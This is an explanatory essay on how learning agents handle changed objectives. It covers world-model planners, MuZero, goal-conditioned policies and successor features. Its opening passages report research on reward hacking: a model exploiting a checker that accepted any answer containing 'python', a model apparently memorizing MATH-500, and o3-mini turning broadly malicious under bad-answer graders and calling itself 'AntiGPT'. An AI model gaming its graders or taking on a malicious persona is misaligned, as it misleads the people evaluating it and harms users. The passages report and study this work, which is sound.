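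Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had memorized the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, but it could not do this for any problem in a newer test. On the fresh arithmetic problems, random and incorrect rewards brought no reliable gain. Memorization may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that such rewards can also help on tests that have not leaked. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the effect of random rewards depends on the starting model and the prompt. When the model trained on meaningless strings of tokens, adding a math instruction changed the outcome sharply. A gain under a bad reward can therefore come from abilities the model already had, so it doesn't show that the model is pursuing what the reward favors.

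The pattern of a checker's errors can matter more than their number. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without errors, although a different model collapsed at 30%. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. When a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", producing that word in effect became the objective, and accuracy on arithmetic tasks was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

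A reversed reward can also change behavior far beyond the subject it covers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded either insecure code or inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. Most of the models learned to get the graders' maximum score. Many also gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, while models rewarded for accurate answers did not. In their written reasoning, some of the models rewarded for bad answers described themselves as characters such as "AntiGPT".

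A grader's score contains very little information, so Wang and colleagues think it probably activated a pattern the model already had. The models also became less coherent as training continued, so the researchers had to test earlier versions. But the change in aims was easy to undo in a related experiment. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, the researchers completely removed its malicious answers by training it further on about 200 harmless examples.

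## Robots and game players that plan inside a learned world model

A robot that plans inside a learned world model can respond to a new reward at its next decision, without training, because the reward only scores the model's predictions. By contrast, OpenAI's reversed reward changed GPT-2's behavior only because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on it. Classical planners and tree searches can also switch objectives without training, but they rely on rules that a programmer wrote. A world model is a network that learns how the world works from data, and gaps in what it learned can make the planner much better at some objectives than others.

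### Model predictive control

The usual method is *model predictive control*, in which the system makes a plan, carries out only the beginning and then plans again. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version for a robot arm:

1. The planner draws several hundred random sequences of actions.
2. The world model predicts the state that each sequence leads to.
3. The planner scores each predicted state by the current objective.
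4. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones around their average, and repeats the prediction and scoring several times.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the final plan, takes a new camera image and starts again.

This way of refining random samples is called the cross-entropy method. Planning again after every action limits the harm from a wrong prediction, because the next plan starts from what the camera shows.

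Suppose a point starts at 0 on a line and can move up to 1 unit in either direction each turn. The planner samples four sequences of two moves.

| Sampled moves | Predicted position | Distance from +2 | Distance from −2 | Distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8, +0.6 | +1.4 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| +0.5, −0.1 | +0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.3, +0.2 | −0.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| −0.9, −0.7 | −1.6 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

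If the objective is to get close to +2, the planner keeps the top two sequences, whose first moves average +0.65. If the user changes the target to −2, the planner keeps the bottom two, whose first moves average −0.6. The predicted positions are the same in both cases.

The search works less well when the reward is for getting far from 0. The best two sequences are now the first and the last, which go in opposite directions, so their first moves average −0.05 and the point hardly moves. Later samples will probably break the tie, but the example shows that a search method can suit some objectives better than others even when the model is perfect.

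### A world model that came before its reward

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration of reward substitution in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first controlled simulated bodies without a task. It was rewarded only for reaching states where the predictions of five small networks differed, a sign that there was still something to learn. Its world model used the design of PlaNet, an earlier agent that learned to predict compact summaries of images.

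The researchers then supplied a reward function and used it to label the recorded experience. They trained a policy for the new task entirely on futures that the world model predicted, so the agent took no further actions in the simulator. Because the planning was amortized into the policy, each new task required training a new policy, though it could reuse the world model.

After 3.5 million steps of exploration, Plan2Explore averaged 564 points out of a possible 1,000 on 20 tasks. Dreamer, a similar agent that had received each task's reward from the start, averaged 695. The gap varied a lot between tasks. Plan2Explore did better than Dreamer at making a one-legged body hop and scored 784 against Dreamer's 889 at making a simulated cheetah run, but it scored only 183 against 921 at making a four-legged body walk.

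### V-JEPA 2-AC

Assran and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a world model for real robots called V-JEPA 2-AC. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict a compact representation of hidden parts of each clip. This representation can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict how the representation changes when a robot arm moves. They trained the second network on less than 62 hours of video of Franka arms, including failed attempts, without rewards or task labels.

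The user sets the objective by supplying a photo of the desired result. The planner scores each action sequence by the distance between the predicted representation and the representation of the photo. Supplying a different photo changes the objective without changing the world model or the planner.

The researchers tested the system in two labs that did not appear in its training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate more than a million robot demonstrations, which they trained further on videos of the same type of arm.

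| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These figures are rough. Placing a box involves grasping it, yet the arm succeeded more often at the whole task than at the grasp alone, so luck or details of the set-up must have affected the results a lot. V-JEPA 2-AC also never had an earlier objective to compare with.

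Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card, with 800 action sequences in each of ten rounds. Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action with only 80 sequences, and the robot never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC was sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

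### Longer tasks and other kinds of goal

For the pick-and-place tasks, Assran and colleagues gave the planner two intermediate photos as well as the final one. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that with only the final photo, the planner failed in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. The arm must first fetch the cup, which can make the scene look less like the goal photo, and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead rejects such moves. With an added photo of the grasp, the same planner succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. The world model was therefore good enough for the task, and the failures came from scoring plans by their similarity to the final photo.

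To solve this, the researchers added a second world model that predicts up to a few seconds ahead in one step. A high-level planner uses it to find a rough route to the goal photo, and the first predicted state on that route becomes the target for the ordinary planner. Given a single goal photo, this system placed the cup in 70% of trials and the box in 60%. Its models had learned from about 130 hours of robot data. π0.5-DROID, a policy that takes instructions in words and was trained on far more data, placed the cup in 68% of trials and the box in 36%.

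These intermediate targets play a similar role to FF's relaxed plans. The system computes them afresh for each goal, so nothing carries over from an earlier one. They also help with distant goals, which are harder to plan for because prediction errors build up over a long plan and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the one-level planner's success rate fell from 84% for goals 25 steps away to 17% for goals 75 steps away, while the two-level planner's fell from 89% to 61%.

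Some objectives, such as escaping a pursuer, cannot be specified with a photo. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the planner normally moved a simulated point toward a target by minimizing a distance. When the researchers reversed the sign of this score, without retraining the model, the point fled from a pursuer instead. It stayed further away than a point controlled by HILP, a method that does not plan. The study's goal-reaching policies could not attempt the task because they can only be given a state to reach.

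However, planning made evaluation about 100 times slower than it was for the methods without a world model. With plenty of good data, the planner reached 79.6% of ordinary goals, while the other five methods reached between 86% and 100%.

Written instructions can provide the score too. In *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the planner compares each predicted future with a description of the task and chooses the action whose future fits best. It solved 87% of 288 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions and scenes, while ten policies that map images and words directly to actions averaged 22%. *LaLa-World* (2026) instead describes each candidate action in a sentence before the model predicts its result.

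### MuZero's model serves one objective

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, also plans with a learned model, using Monte Carlo tree search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without knowing their rules, and set a new record on 57 Atari video games.

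Its model learns from a very different signal. After each imagined action, the model must predict the reward, the value of the new position and the moves that a search would favor there. Training reduces

Σ (reward error + value error + policy error),

summed over the current position and five imagined steps, plus a term that keeps the network's weights small. The model updates a hidden state from one imagined step to the next, but nothing requires that state to match the real one or to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

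All three predictions depend on the objective. Changing how an Atari game awards points would mean replacing the reward predictor, the value estimates and the preferences over moves. Even then, the search would rely on a hidden state that may lack information that the new scoring depends on.

In Atari, much of the trained MuZero's skill is also in its policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it played well when it chose moves with that network alone. Extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues later studied eight tasks in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and concluded that planning helps MuZero most during training. A new reward would therefore make much of what MuZero learned from that planning out of date.

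He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the model more directly. They trained 80 agents on Breakout and two simpler control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. In many situations, they compared the model's predicted rewards with the true rewards for every possible short sequence of actions. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

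The researchers then removed the policy's influence from the search, so it could explore all actions equally. With the learned model, this search was much worse at balancing the pole than with a perfect model, and it failed completely in the other two tasks. The policy normally keeps MuZero's search close to familiar actions, where the learned model is more accurate.

He et al. varied the policies but not the rewards. Their result still matters for a changed reward, because a new reward usually makes different actions best. To find those actions, the search has to evaluate behavior that the old policy rarely produced, which is where the model is least reliable. Actually changing the reward could give even worse results, since the reward predictor would also be wrong.

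### New levels and new tasks

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes new levels, which change a game's layout or appearance but keep roughly the same reward, from new tasks, which change the reward.

MuZero played fairly well on new levels. On 16 games with computer-generated levels, it scored 0.50, where 0 is the minimum score and 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.36 for a similar agent without a model. Also training the model to predict its own future representations raised the score to 0.64.

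MuZero did much worse on new tasks. On ML-10, a set of robot-arm tasks, it succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at the ten training tasks but only 26.5% at new ones. On the larger ML-45, the rates were 77.2% and 17.7%. The agent without a model succeeded in 6.8% of attempts at the new tasks in ML-10 and 10.8% in ML-45, so planning seems to have helped somewhat.

However, these figures probably exaggerate how badly MuZero's skill transfers. The agent didn't receive the new reward function and had to infer the task from the last 15 images, so a failure could mean that it couldn't do the task or that it didn't know which task to do. Plan2Explore, by contrast, received each new reward function. After further training on the new tasks, MuZero reached 94.1% on ML-10 and 76.7% on ML-45.

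### How an old objective can persist

A world-model planner with no stored goal can still do better on an old objective, because its earlier behavior determined what data its model was trained on. Sekar and colleagues tested this with the simulated cheetah. They took data that Dreamer had gathered while learning to run forward and used it to train policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction. These policies did about as badly as those based on random exploration. Plan2Explore did well at all of these tasks, so the poor results came from the data rather than the type of model.

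Sobal and colleagues found a similar effect in a world of two rooms joined by a door. When none of the training data showed the point passing through the door, their planner's success at reaching the other room fell from 79.6% to 34.4%. HILP reached every goal with the same data, so the data was still usable, but Sobal's planner used it poorly.

The training signal can also favor an old objective by determining which details the model keeps. Anand and colleagues trained a separate network to redraw the screen from MuZero's hidden state. In the game Chaser, the state held the character's exact current position but lost it when the model predicted five steps ahead. A version that also had to reconstruct the image kept track of the character. On the new robot tasks, reconstruction made almost no difference, with success rates of 25.0% on ML-10 and 18.5% on ML-45, so lost detail was probably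 not the main obstacle there.

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, try to prevent this kind of loss by dividing the model's state. One part contains explicit symbols, and the reward predictor can use only those. A user can then supply any new reward defined on the same symbols without collecting more experience, but still can't state a reward that depends on anything else.

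Finally, many planners add a value estimate where they stop looking ahead, as MuZero's search does at the end of every branch. An estimate based on an old reward can bias the planner toward the old goal, like the outdated value table of the robot on the tiles.

V-JEPA 2-AC avoids this problem because it has no value estimate, but without one it needs intermediate photos or a second planner to reach a distant goal.

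### How planners exploit a model's errors

Like the molecule generator, a planner that picks the highest predicted score tends to pick options that the model overrates. Suppose 800 plans are equally good and the model's errors in scoring them are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best-looking plan will seem about 3.2 points better than it is, compared with about 2.4 points if there are only 80 plans. Errors for similar plans are usually correlated, which weakens the effect, but drawing new samples around the highest-scoring plans can strengthen it.

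Free search in MuZero may have failed because the search exploited errors in this way, although poor predictions alone could also have caused the failure. A new objective increases the risk when it leads the search toward actions that are rare in the data.

A low average prediction error is weak evidence that a world model will plan well. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to infer which action had caused a change from one state to the next. The networks' accuracy on real changes tracked planning success much better than the world model's prediction error did. For some world models, a network could easily infer the action from predicted changes but failed on real ones. The predictions of such a model differ between actions in ways that don't match the actions' real effects, so its ranking of plans can be wrong.

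The robot planners reduce the risk by restricting the search. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were unusual in the training data. The two-level planner limits high-level actions to the range that covers the middle 96% of those seen in training. These limits keep the search where the model is more reliable, but they rule out any objective that requires less common movements.

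## Policies that take a target state as an input

V-JEPA 2-AC spent 16 seconds searching for each movement toward the state in a goal photo. A *goal-conditioned policy* is a trained network that takes the target state as an input and outputs an action immediately, without searching. Changing that input changes the objective, but how well the policy reaches a new goal depends on what the network learned from other goals.

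### One value function for many goals

An ordinary value function, V(s), covers only one objective. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained a network that takes the goal *g* as a second input. For the robot on the nine tiles, the best possible V(s, g) is 0.9^*d*, where *d* is the number of moves from *s* to *g*. If the charger moves to another corner, the robot evaluates the neighbouring tiles with the new *g* and steps to the one with the highest value. If the values are accurate, repeating this takes it to the new corner.

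An earlier system, Horde, learned a separate value function for each goal. It could train all of them at once from the same experience, but it had no value function for a goal that wasn't on its list. A single network that takes the goal as an input can use the similarity between goals. On the open grid, moving the charger by one tile changes every distance by one move, so every value rises or falls by about a tenth.

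To handle a goal it never trained on, the network has to learn how the distance between two places depends on both of them. Coordinates give only a rough estimate of this distance, because two adjacent tiles can be many moves apart if a wall separates them.

Schaul and colleagues' preferred design converts the state into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and the goal into another, ψ(g). It then combines the two lists into one value, for example by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. To train it, they first arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and found a short list for each state and each goal that together roughly reproduced the table. They then trained one network to produce the state lists and another to produce the goal lists. Training this way was about ten times faster than training on the values directly.

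In a small grid world with deadly lava, the researchers trained on a random half of the possible goals, and the resulting policy was also useful for the other half. A harder test used a four-room maze with training goals in only three rooms. On goals in the fourth room, the policy scored 24%, where 0% is random behavior and 100% is the best possible. Training had included that room's tiles as states, though never as goals.

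A network with a low zero-shot score on new goals can still learn them faster because of its earlier training. In another test, Schaul and colleagues continued training on the new goals. A network that had already learned other goals performed well after about 1,000 samples, while an untrained one needed about 100,000.

### Learning from failed attempts

Binary rewards make goal-reaching hard to learn. If the agent never reaches the goal, every attempt gets the same reward and the agent can't tell which actions were better. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, solved this by treating a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another:

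1. The agent tries to reach a goal *g*, with some random exploration.
2. It stores every step of the attempt, together with *g* and the reward.
3. It picks a goal *g′* that the attempt did reach, such as the final state, and stores the same steps again with *g′* and recalculated rewards.
4. It trains on a random sample of stored steps and starts another attempt.

Suppose a state consists of three bits and each action flips one of them. The reward is 0 for a move that produces the target and −1 for any other move. The agent starts at 000, tries to reach 111 and ends at 010.

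| Action | State before | State after | Reward for 111 | Reward for 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the first bit | 000 | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the second bit | 100 | 110 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the first bit | 110 | 010 | −1 | 0 |

The original rewards are all the same, but the relabeled ones show that flipping the first bit of 110 leads to 010. The agent stores what it learns in Q(s, a, g), the value of taking action *a* in state *s* when the goal is *g*, and updates it toward

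r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action, a′. If an attempt ends at its target and γ is 1, the three actions in the table get values of −2, −1 and 0 for the goal 010.

The attempt took three moves to reach a state one bit flip from where it started, and a policy that imitated it would copy the detour. Q-learning gives the first of those moves a value of −2. Once any stored attempt flips the second bit of 000, that flip gets a value of 0, so the agent prefers it.

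Relabeling is valid here because the goal affects which action the agent chooses but not what the action does. Flipping the first bit of 110 produces 010 whatever the goal. The update needs only the state, the action, the next state and a reward that the program can calculate for any goal. Learning methods that can use actions chosen by a different policy are called *off-policy*. An on-policy method would need the actions that its current policy would choose for the goal 010, but these actions were chosen for the goal 111.

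In the experiment, Q-learning with relabeling easily solved this task with up to 50 bits, or about a quadrillion possible states. Without relabeling, it failed beyond 13 bits.

Relabeling can mislead the agent when the same action has random results, because the agent picks the new goal after seeing the outcome. Suppose a lever takes the robot to tile A one time in ten and to tile B otherwise. In 100 attempts to reach A, the lever works 10 times. Relabeling adds a copy of each attempt with the tile it reached as the goal, so 10 copies count as successes at A and 90 as successes at B. The records for A now contain 20 successes in 110 attempts, or 18%, although the true rate is 10%. If the agent kept only the relabeled copies, the lever would appear to reach A every time.

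Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a place beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The goal was the object's target position. The learning algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabeling and none without it, although for lifting the researchers had to start half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. It succeeded in all five after the researchers retrained it with simulated measurement errors of about 1 cm.

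The training and test goals came from the same region, so these results show only that the policy could handle new goals that lay between familiar ones. The policy also learned faster when it practised many goals than when it practised only one, so in this case being able to switch goals didn't make it less skilled.

### Contrastive learning and very deep networks

*Contrastive* goal-conditioned learning needs no reward function. For each step in an attempt, it takes one state from later in the same attempt and several from other attempts, and trains a network to pick out the state that really followed. The network converts the state and action into a list of numbers φ(s, a) and each possible goal into ψ(g), and scores a pair by how close the two lists are:

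f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖.

Training reduces

−log [exp f(s, a, g₁) / Σ exp f(s, a, gⱼ)],

where g₁ is the state that followed and the sum includes g₁ and the others. If the right state is at a distance of 1 and two wrong ones are each at a distance of 3, the network gives the right one a probability of 79%, and training moves it closer. A separate policy network then learns to choose actions with a high score for whatever goal it receives.

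In principle, a lucky outcome doesn't distort these scores the way it distorts relabeled Q-learning, because the network has to predict how often the lever leads to A, counting the attempts that ended at B. However, the network learns what followed each action in past attempts, and those results may be much worse than what a better policy could achieve.

Most goal-reaching networks have only a few layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with 4 to 64 layers on ten simulated tasks, and with up to 1,024 in one maze. The agents gathered their own experience and were scored on how many of 1,000 time steps they spent near the goal. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to 64 raised the score from 13 to 649 for a humanoid, from 61 to 441 for a four-legged "ant" in a large maze, and from 308 to 762 for an arm pushing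 an object. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 256 layers, the humanoid learned to throw itself over a wall.

Depth also changed how the networks measured distance. In one maze, the ant had to start by moving away from its goal. The 4-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer network's values followed the corridor.

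To test whether such networks could reach goals further away than any in training, the researchers trained the ant only on goals up to 3 units from its starting point and then gave it goals 4 to 6 units away. A 4-layer network reached only the nearest test goal, while a 64-layer network sometimes reached even the furthest. This is evidence that a trained policy can combine short trips into a longer one without a planner, although it did not do so reliably.

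The larger networks still depended on good data. A deep network that learned only from experience gathered by a shallow one did about as badly as another shallow network. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on fixed sets of recorded data, performance dropped sharply in two of three environments as depth increased from 4 layers to 64.

### Tests on recorded data

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for policies that learn to reach goals entirely from recordings that contain states and actions but no rewards. Each task has five test goals, and the score is the average success rate across them.

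The table compares four of the tested methods. GCBC imitates recorded actions that led to a goal. GCIQL is a form of Q-learning that tries to estimate the value of the best behavior the data supports. CRL uses contrastive learning. HIQL has two levels. One policy picks an intermediate state, and another treats that state as its goal. In the mazes, the "long" recordings show paths between random places. The "short" ones cover at most four maze cells each, so a policy may have to join up to eight of them to reach a test goal.

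| Task | Recordings | GCBC | GCIQL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | Long | 24% | 34% | 83% | 91% |
| Ant, large maze | Short | 3% | 7% | 11% | 67% |
| Ant, giant maze | Long | 0% | 0% | 16% | 65% |
| Ant, giant maze | Short | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | Long | 8% | 27% | 60% | 89% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | Short | 29% | 12% | 36% | 88% |
| Arm, one cube | Random moves | 6% | 68% | 19% | 15% |
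| Arm, two cubes | Random moves | 1% | 40% | 10% | 6% |
| Arm, three cubes | Random moves | 1% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Arm, 3×3 buttons | Random presses | 2% | 95% | 3% | 12% |
| Arm, 4×6 buttons | Random presses | 0% | 12% | 4% | 3% |

CRL lost most of its ability in the large maze when the recordings were short, as expected, since no recording leads from the start to a distant goal. In theory, Q-learning can join recordings, because a good value at the end of one can pass back through another that leads there, but GCIQL reached only 7% of goals. HIQL did much better, probably because each of its two policies has an easier task. It still reached only 2% of goals in the giant maze, so intermediate goals help with moderate distances but can't always make up for short recordings.

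The button puzzles test whether a policy can combine actions into patterns it has not seen. Pressing a button changes the color of that button and its neighbours, and the goal is a particular color pattern. Nine buttons allow only 512 patterns, so random presses can cover all of them. Twenty-four buttons allow almost 17 million, and GCIQL's success rate falls from 95% to 12%. Some of the larger puzzles also require more than 20 presses, so unfamiliar patterns are probably only part of the difficulty.

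Variety in the recordings can matter more than quality. In one experiment with a single cube, Park and colleagues varied the random noise in an expert's movements. Success fell from 99% with a suitable amount of noise to 6% with none. An expert that makes no mistakes never shows what to do in the states just beside its usual path, so a policy that drifts into one of them has no examples to follow.

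Random events also cause problems. One version of the large maze has holes that send the agent to a randomly chosen exit, one of which is a dead end. QRL, a method that learns distances between states, reached 86% of goals when it controlled a simple point in the ordinary large maze, but only 4% in the version with holes. QRL has no separate value for each action, so it can treat a lucky jump as if the agent could choose it. The bias in the lever example is similar but has a different cause.

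Newer methods have raised the averages. Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026), in *MSPR*, trained a single-level policy whose network also learned to predict the next state, the future reward and the action that leads toward the goal. It averaged 67% on 12 tasks with direct measurements of the state, compared with 54% for HIQL. On five tasks with camera images it averaged 68%, behind HIQL. Other researchers have improved the choice of intermediate goals. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that generating intermediate goals gave substantially better results than single-level policies in most environments with short recordings. *NFTR* (2026), another two-level method, came first or second in every maze test with short recordings or random events.

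These averages can hide large differences between goals. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) lists results for each of five test goals in a large maze, where the policy controls a simple point. One method, IVL, averaged 48%, but its success rates on the five goals were 94%, 0%, 100%, 3% and 44%. The goal it never reached was reachable, since contrastive learning succeeded on it 42% of the time.

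A test with a single goal can give a misleading picture of transfer. On an older benchmark that used one goal in the ant's large maze, GCIQL succeeded 64% of the time and QRL 37% on one set of recordings. With OGBench's five goals in the same maze, QRL succeeded 75% of the time and GCIQL 34%. The recordings also differed, and the older ones were designed around the single goal, so the number of goals may not explain the whole reversal.

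### What a target state leaves out

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) treats goal-reaching as a special case of pursuing any reward function from some large set without further training. The robot on the tiles, for example, has nine target states but infinitely many possible reward functions.

A goal can be broader than one exact state. Andrychowicz and colleagues allowed a goal to be any yes-or-no condition on a state. In their robot tasks, the box had to be in the right place but the arm could be anywhere. Their training method only needs an easy way to find a goal that a given state satisfies. OGBench gives the policy a complete state as its goal, even when success depends on only part of it, so the policy has to infer which details matter.

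Even a broad condition on the final state doesn't specify how to reach it, and the same is true of a basic PDDL goal. Suppose the robot has to reach the opposite corner without crossing the centre tile. Four of the six shortest routes cross it, and a policy that receives only the target has no information that rules them out. A user could send the robot to the bottom-right corner first, but then the user is doing part of the planning. Some objectives, such as fleeing from the pursuer in Sobal and colleagues' experiment, don't have a fixed target.

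Goals that involve maintaining a condition are also difficult to express as a target state. An OGBench run ends as soon as the agent reaches its goal, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent can stay there. Wang and colleagues counted the time spent near the goal, which rewards staying in one place. But a user who wants the robot to keep walking at a steady speed, or to keep its battery between two levels while it works, can't describe this as one state to reach.

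A goal-conditioned policy also can't choose among several goals. Suppose the top-right charger is worth 1 and four moves away, while a weaker charger is worth 0.8 and one move away. If the run ends at the first charger the robot reaches, a separate program can multiply each goal's worth by V(s, g). The distant charger gets 0.656 and the near one 0.72, so the program sends the robot to the near one.

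This calculation fails when the robot can collect several rewards. Suppose the top-left and bottom-right corners each give a reward of 1 on the first visit, and the robot starts in the bottom-left corner. Each reward is two moves away and worth 0.81 on its own, for a total of 1.62. But after the robot reaches one corner, the other is four moves away, so the most it can get is 0.81 + 0.9⁶, or about 1.34. Each value is correct for its own goal, but finding the best plan for both requires either a search or a network trained on reward functions that combine goals.

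## Networks trained once and then given any reward function

Some networks accept a whole reward function as input, compressed into a short list of numbers. This allows objectives that a single target state can't express, such as having a robot collect two rewards or reach a corner without crossing the centre tile. Researchers train the network before anyone has specified a reward. When a user later has a new reward function, they compute its list of numbers and feed it in, and the network chooses actions immediately, without searching.

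### Successor features

These networks build on the successor representation, whose table of expected visits is specific to one policy. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) modified it by storing several policies and by tracking a few *features* of what happens rather than visits to every state.

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w·φ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its expected future features:

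Q(s, a) = w·ψ(s, a).

Here ψ(s, a), the *successor features*, lists the discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the policy. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal that values food and water differently depending on whether it is hungry or thirsty, so its weights change while the effects of its actions stay the same.

Suppose the robot on the nine tiles starts in the bottom-right corner. A charger is in the top-right corner and dirt is in the bottom-left corner, each two moves away. The first feature is 1 when the robot reaches the charger, which ends the run, and the second is 1 when it cleans up the dirt. One stored policy goes to the charger, so its successor features from the start are (0.81, 0). The other goes to the dirt and stays there, which gives (0, 0.81).

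| Weight on charging | Weight on cleaning | Value of charging policy | Value of cleaning policy | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.405 | Charge |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.81 | Clean |

The robot can repeat this comparison before every move, evaluating each action with each stored policy. With the second set of weights, it cleans up the dirt and then, because the charging policy now has the higher value, goes to the charger, although neither stored policy does both. Barreto and colleagues proved that this procedure never does worse than the best stored policy if the values are exact. If the values are wrong by up to ε, it does worse by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

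The robot can still miss the best plan. With the first set of weights, it goes straight to the charger, which is worth 0.81, although cleaning first and then charging would be worth 0.405 + 0.531, or about 0.94. No stored policy does both jobs, and the robot can't find the combination by looking only one move ahead.

The choice of features also matters. If the features are the robot's two coordinates, a weighted sum can reward going up or right but can't reward stopping in the middle. A few good features can be enough, though. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) describe a ring of *n* positions on which an agent can step either way. Two features, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle, are enough to produce the best policy for reaching any position.

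### The forward-backward method

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, found a way to learn the features and a continuous range of policies together. They train two networks, a forward network F and a backward network B, to satisfy

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′).

M is the discounted number of times the agent will visit state s′ if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the policy labelled *z*, which is a list of numbers. ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data. F and B each output a list as long as *z*. F's list summarizes where the agent will go, and B's summarizes how agents get to s′.

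The rest follows in four steps:

1. An action's value is the reward of every state multiplied by the expected visits to it, Q = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′).
2. Substituting the approximation for M gives Q = F(s, a, z)·Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′).
3. The sum is the average of r(s)B(s) over the training data. It doesn't depend on the policy, so the user can compute it once from the reward function. Its value, E[r(s)B(s)], becomes the new *z*.
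4. The value is now Q = F(s, a, z)·z, and the policy labelled *z* takes the action for which this is highest.

In the last step, the policy always chooses the best action according to its own value function. No change of action could improve it, so it is optimal for *r*.

The nine-tile example has an exact solution. If every tile is equally common in the data, B can represent each tile as a list of nine numbers, with a 9 in that tile's position and zeros elsewhere. Then *z* is the list of the nine rewards, and F contains the expected visits under the best policy for those rewards. The method is therefore a successor representation with a different policy for every reward function, which removes the original's limitation to a single policy.

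Training requires no rewards. The program takes a recorded move, a random *z* and a random state s′. The expected number of future visits to s′, counted from the state before the move, should equal the chance that the move leads directly to s′ plus γ times the expected number counted from the next state. The program adjusts F and B to reduce any mismatch.

A user can also build an objective by hand. For a single target, the user sets *z* to B(target). To send the robot to the opposite corner while avoiding the centre, the user sets *z* to B(corner) − λB(centre), where λ is the size of the penalty. Touati and Ollivier used this formula successfully in mazes and in a version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and they used B(first) + B(second) to send an agent to the nearer of two targets. A goal-conditioned policy cannot take either of these combined objectives as input.

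### What happens when the reward is reversed

Negating the reward function turns *z* into −*z*, since every term in the average changes sign. The new action value, F(s, a, −z)·(−z), is generally not the negative of the old one, because F(s, a, −z) describes the visits of a different policy. If *z* sends the robot to a charger, −*z* should keep it away from the charger for as long as possible, which takes more than knowing the fastest way there.

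The label for a reversed objective is therefore easy to compute, but the network will pursue that objective competently only if training also made F accurate at −*z*. Touati and Ollivier drew their training labels from a distribution centered on zero, so −*z* was as likely to be drawn as *z*. The recorded moves might still contain much more of one behavior than of its opposite.

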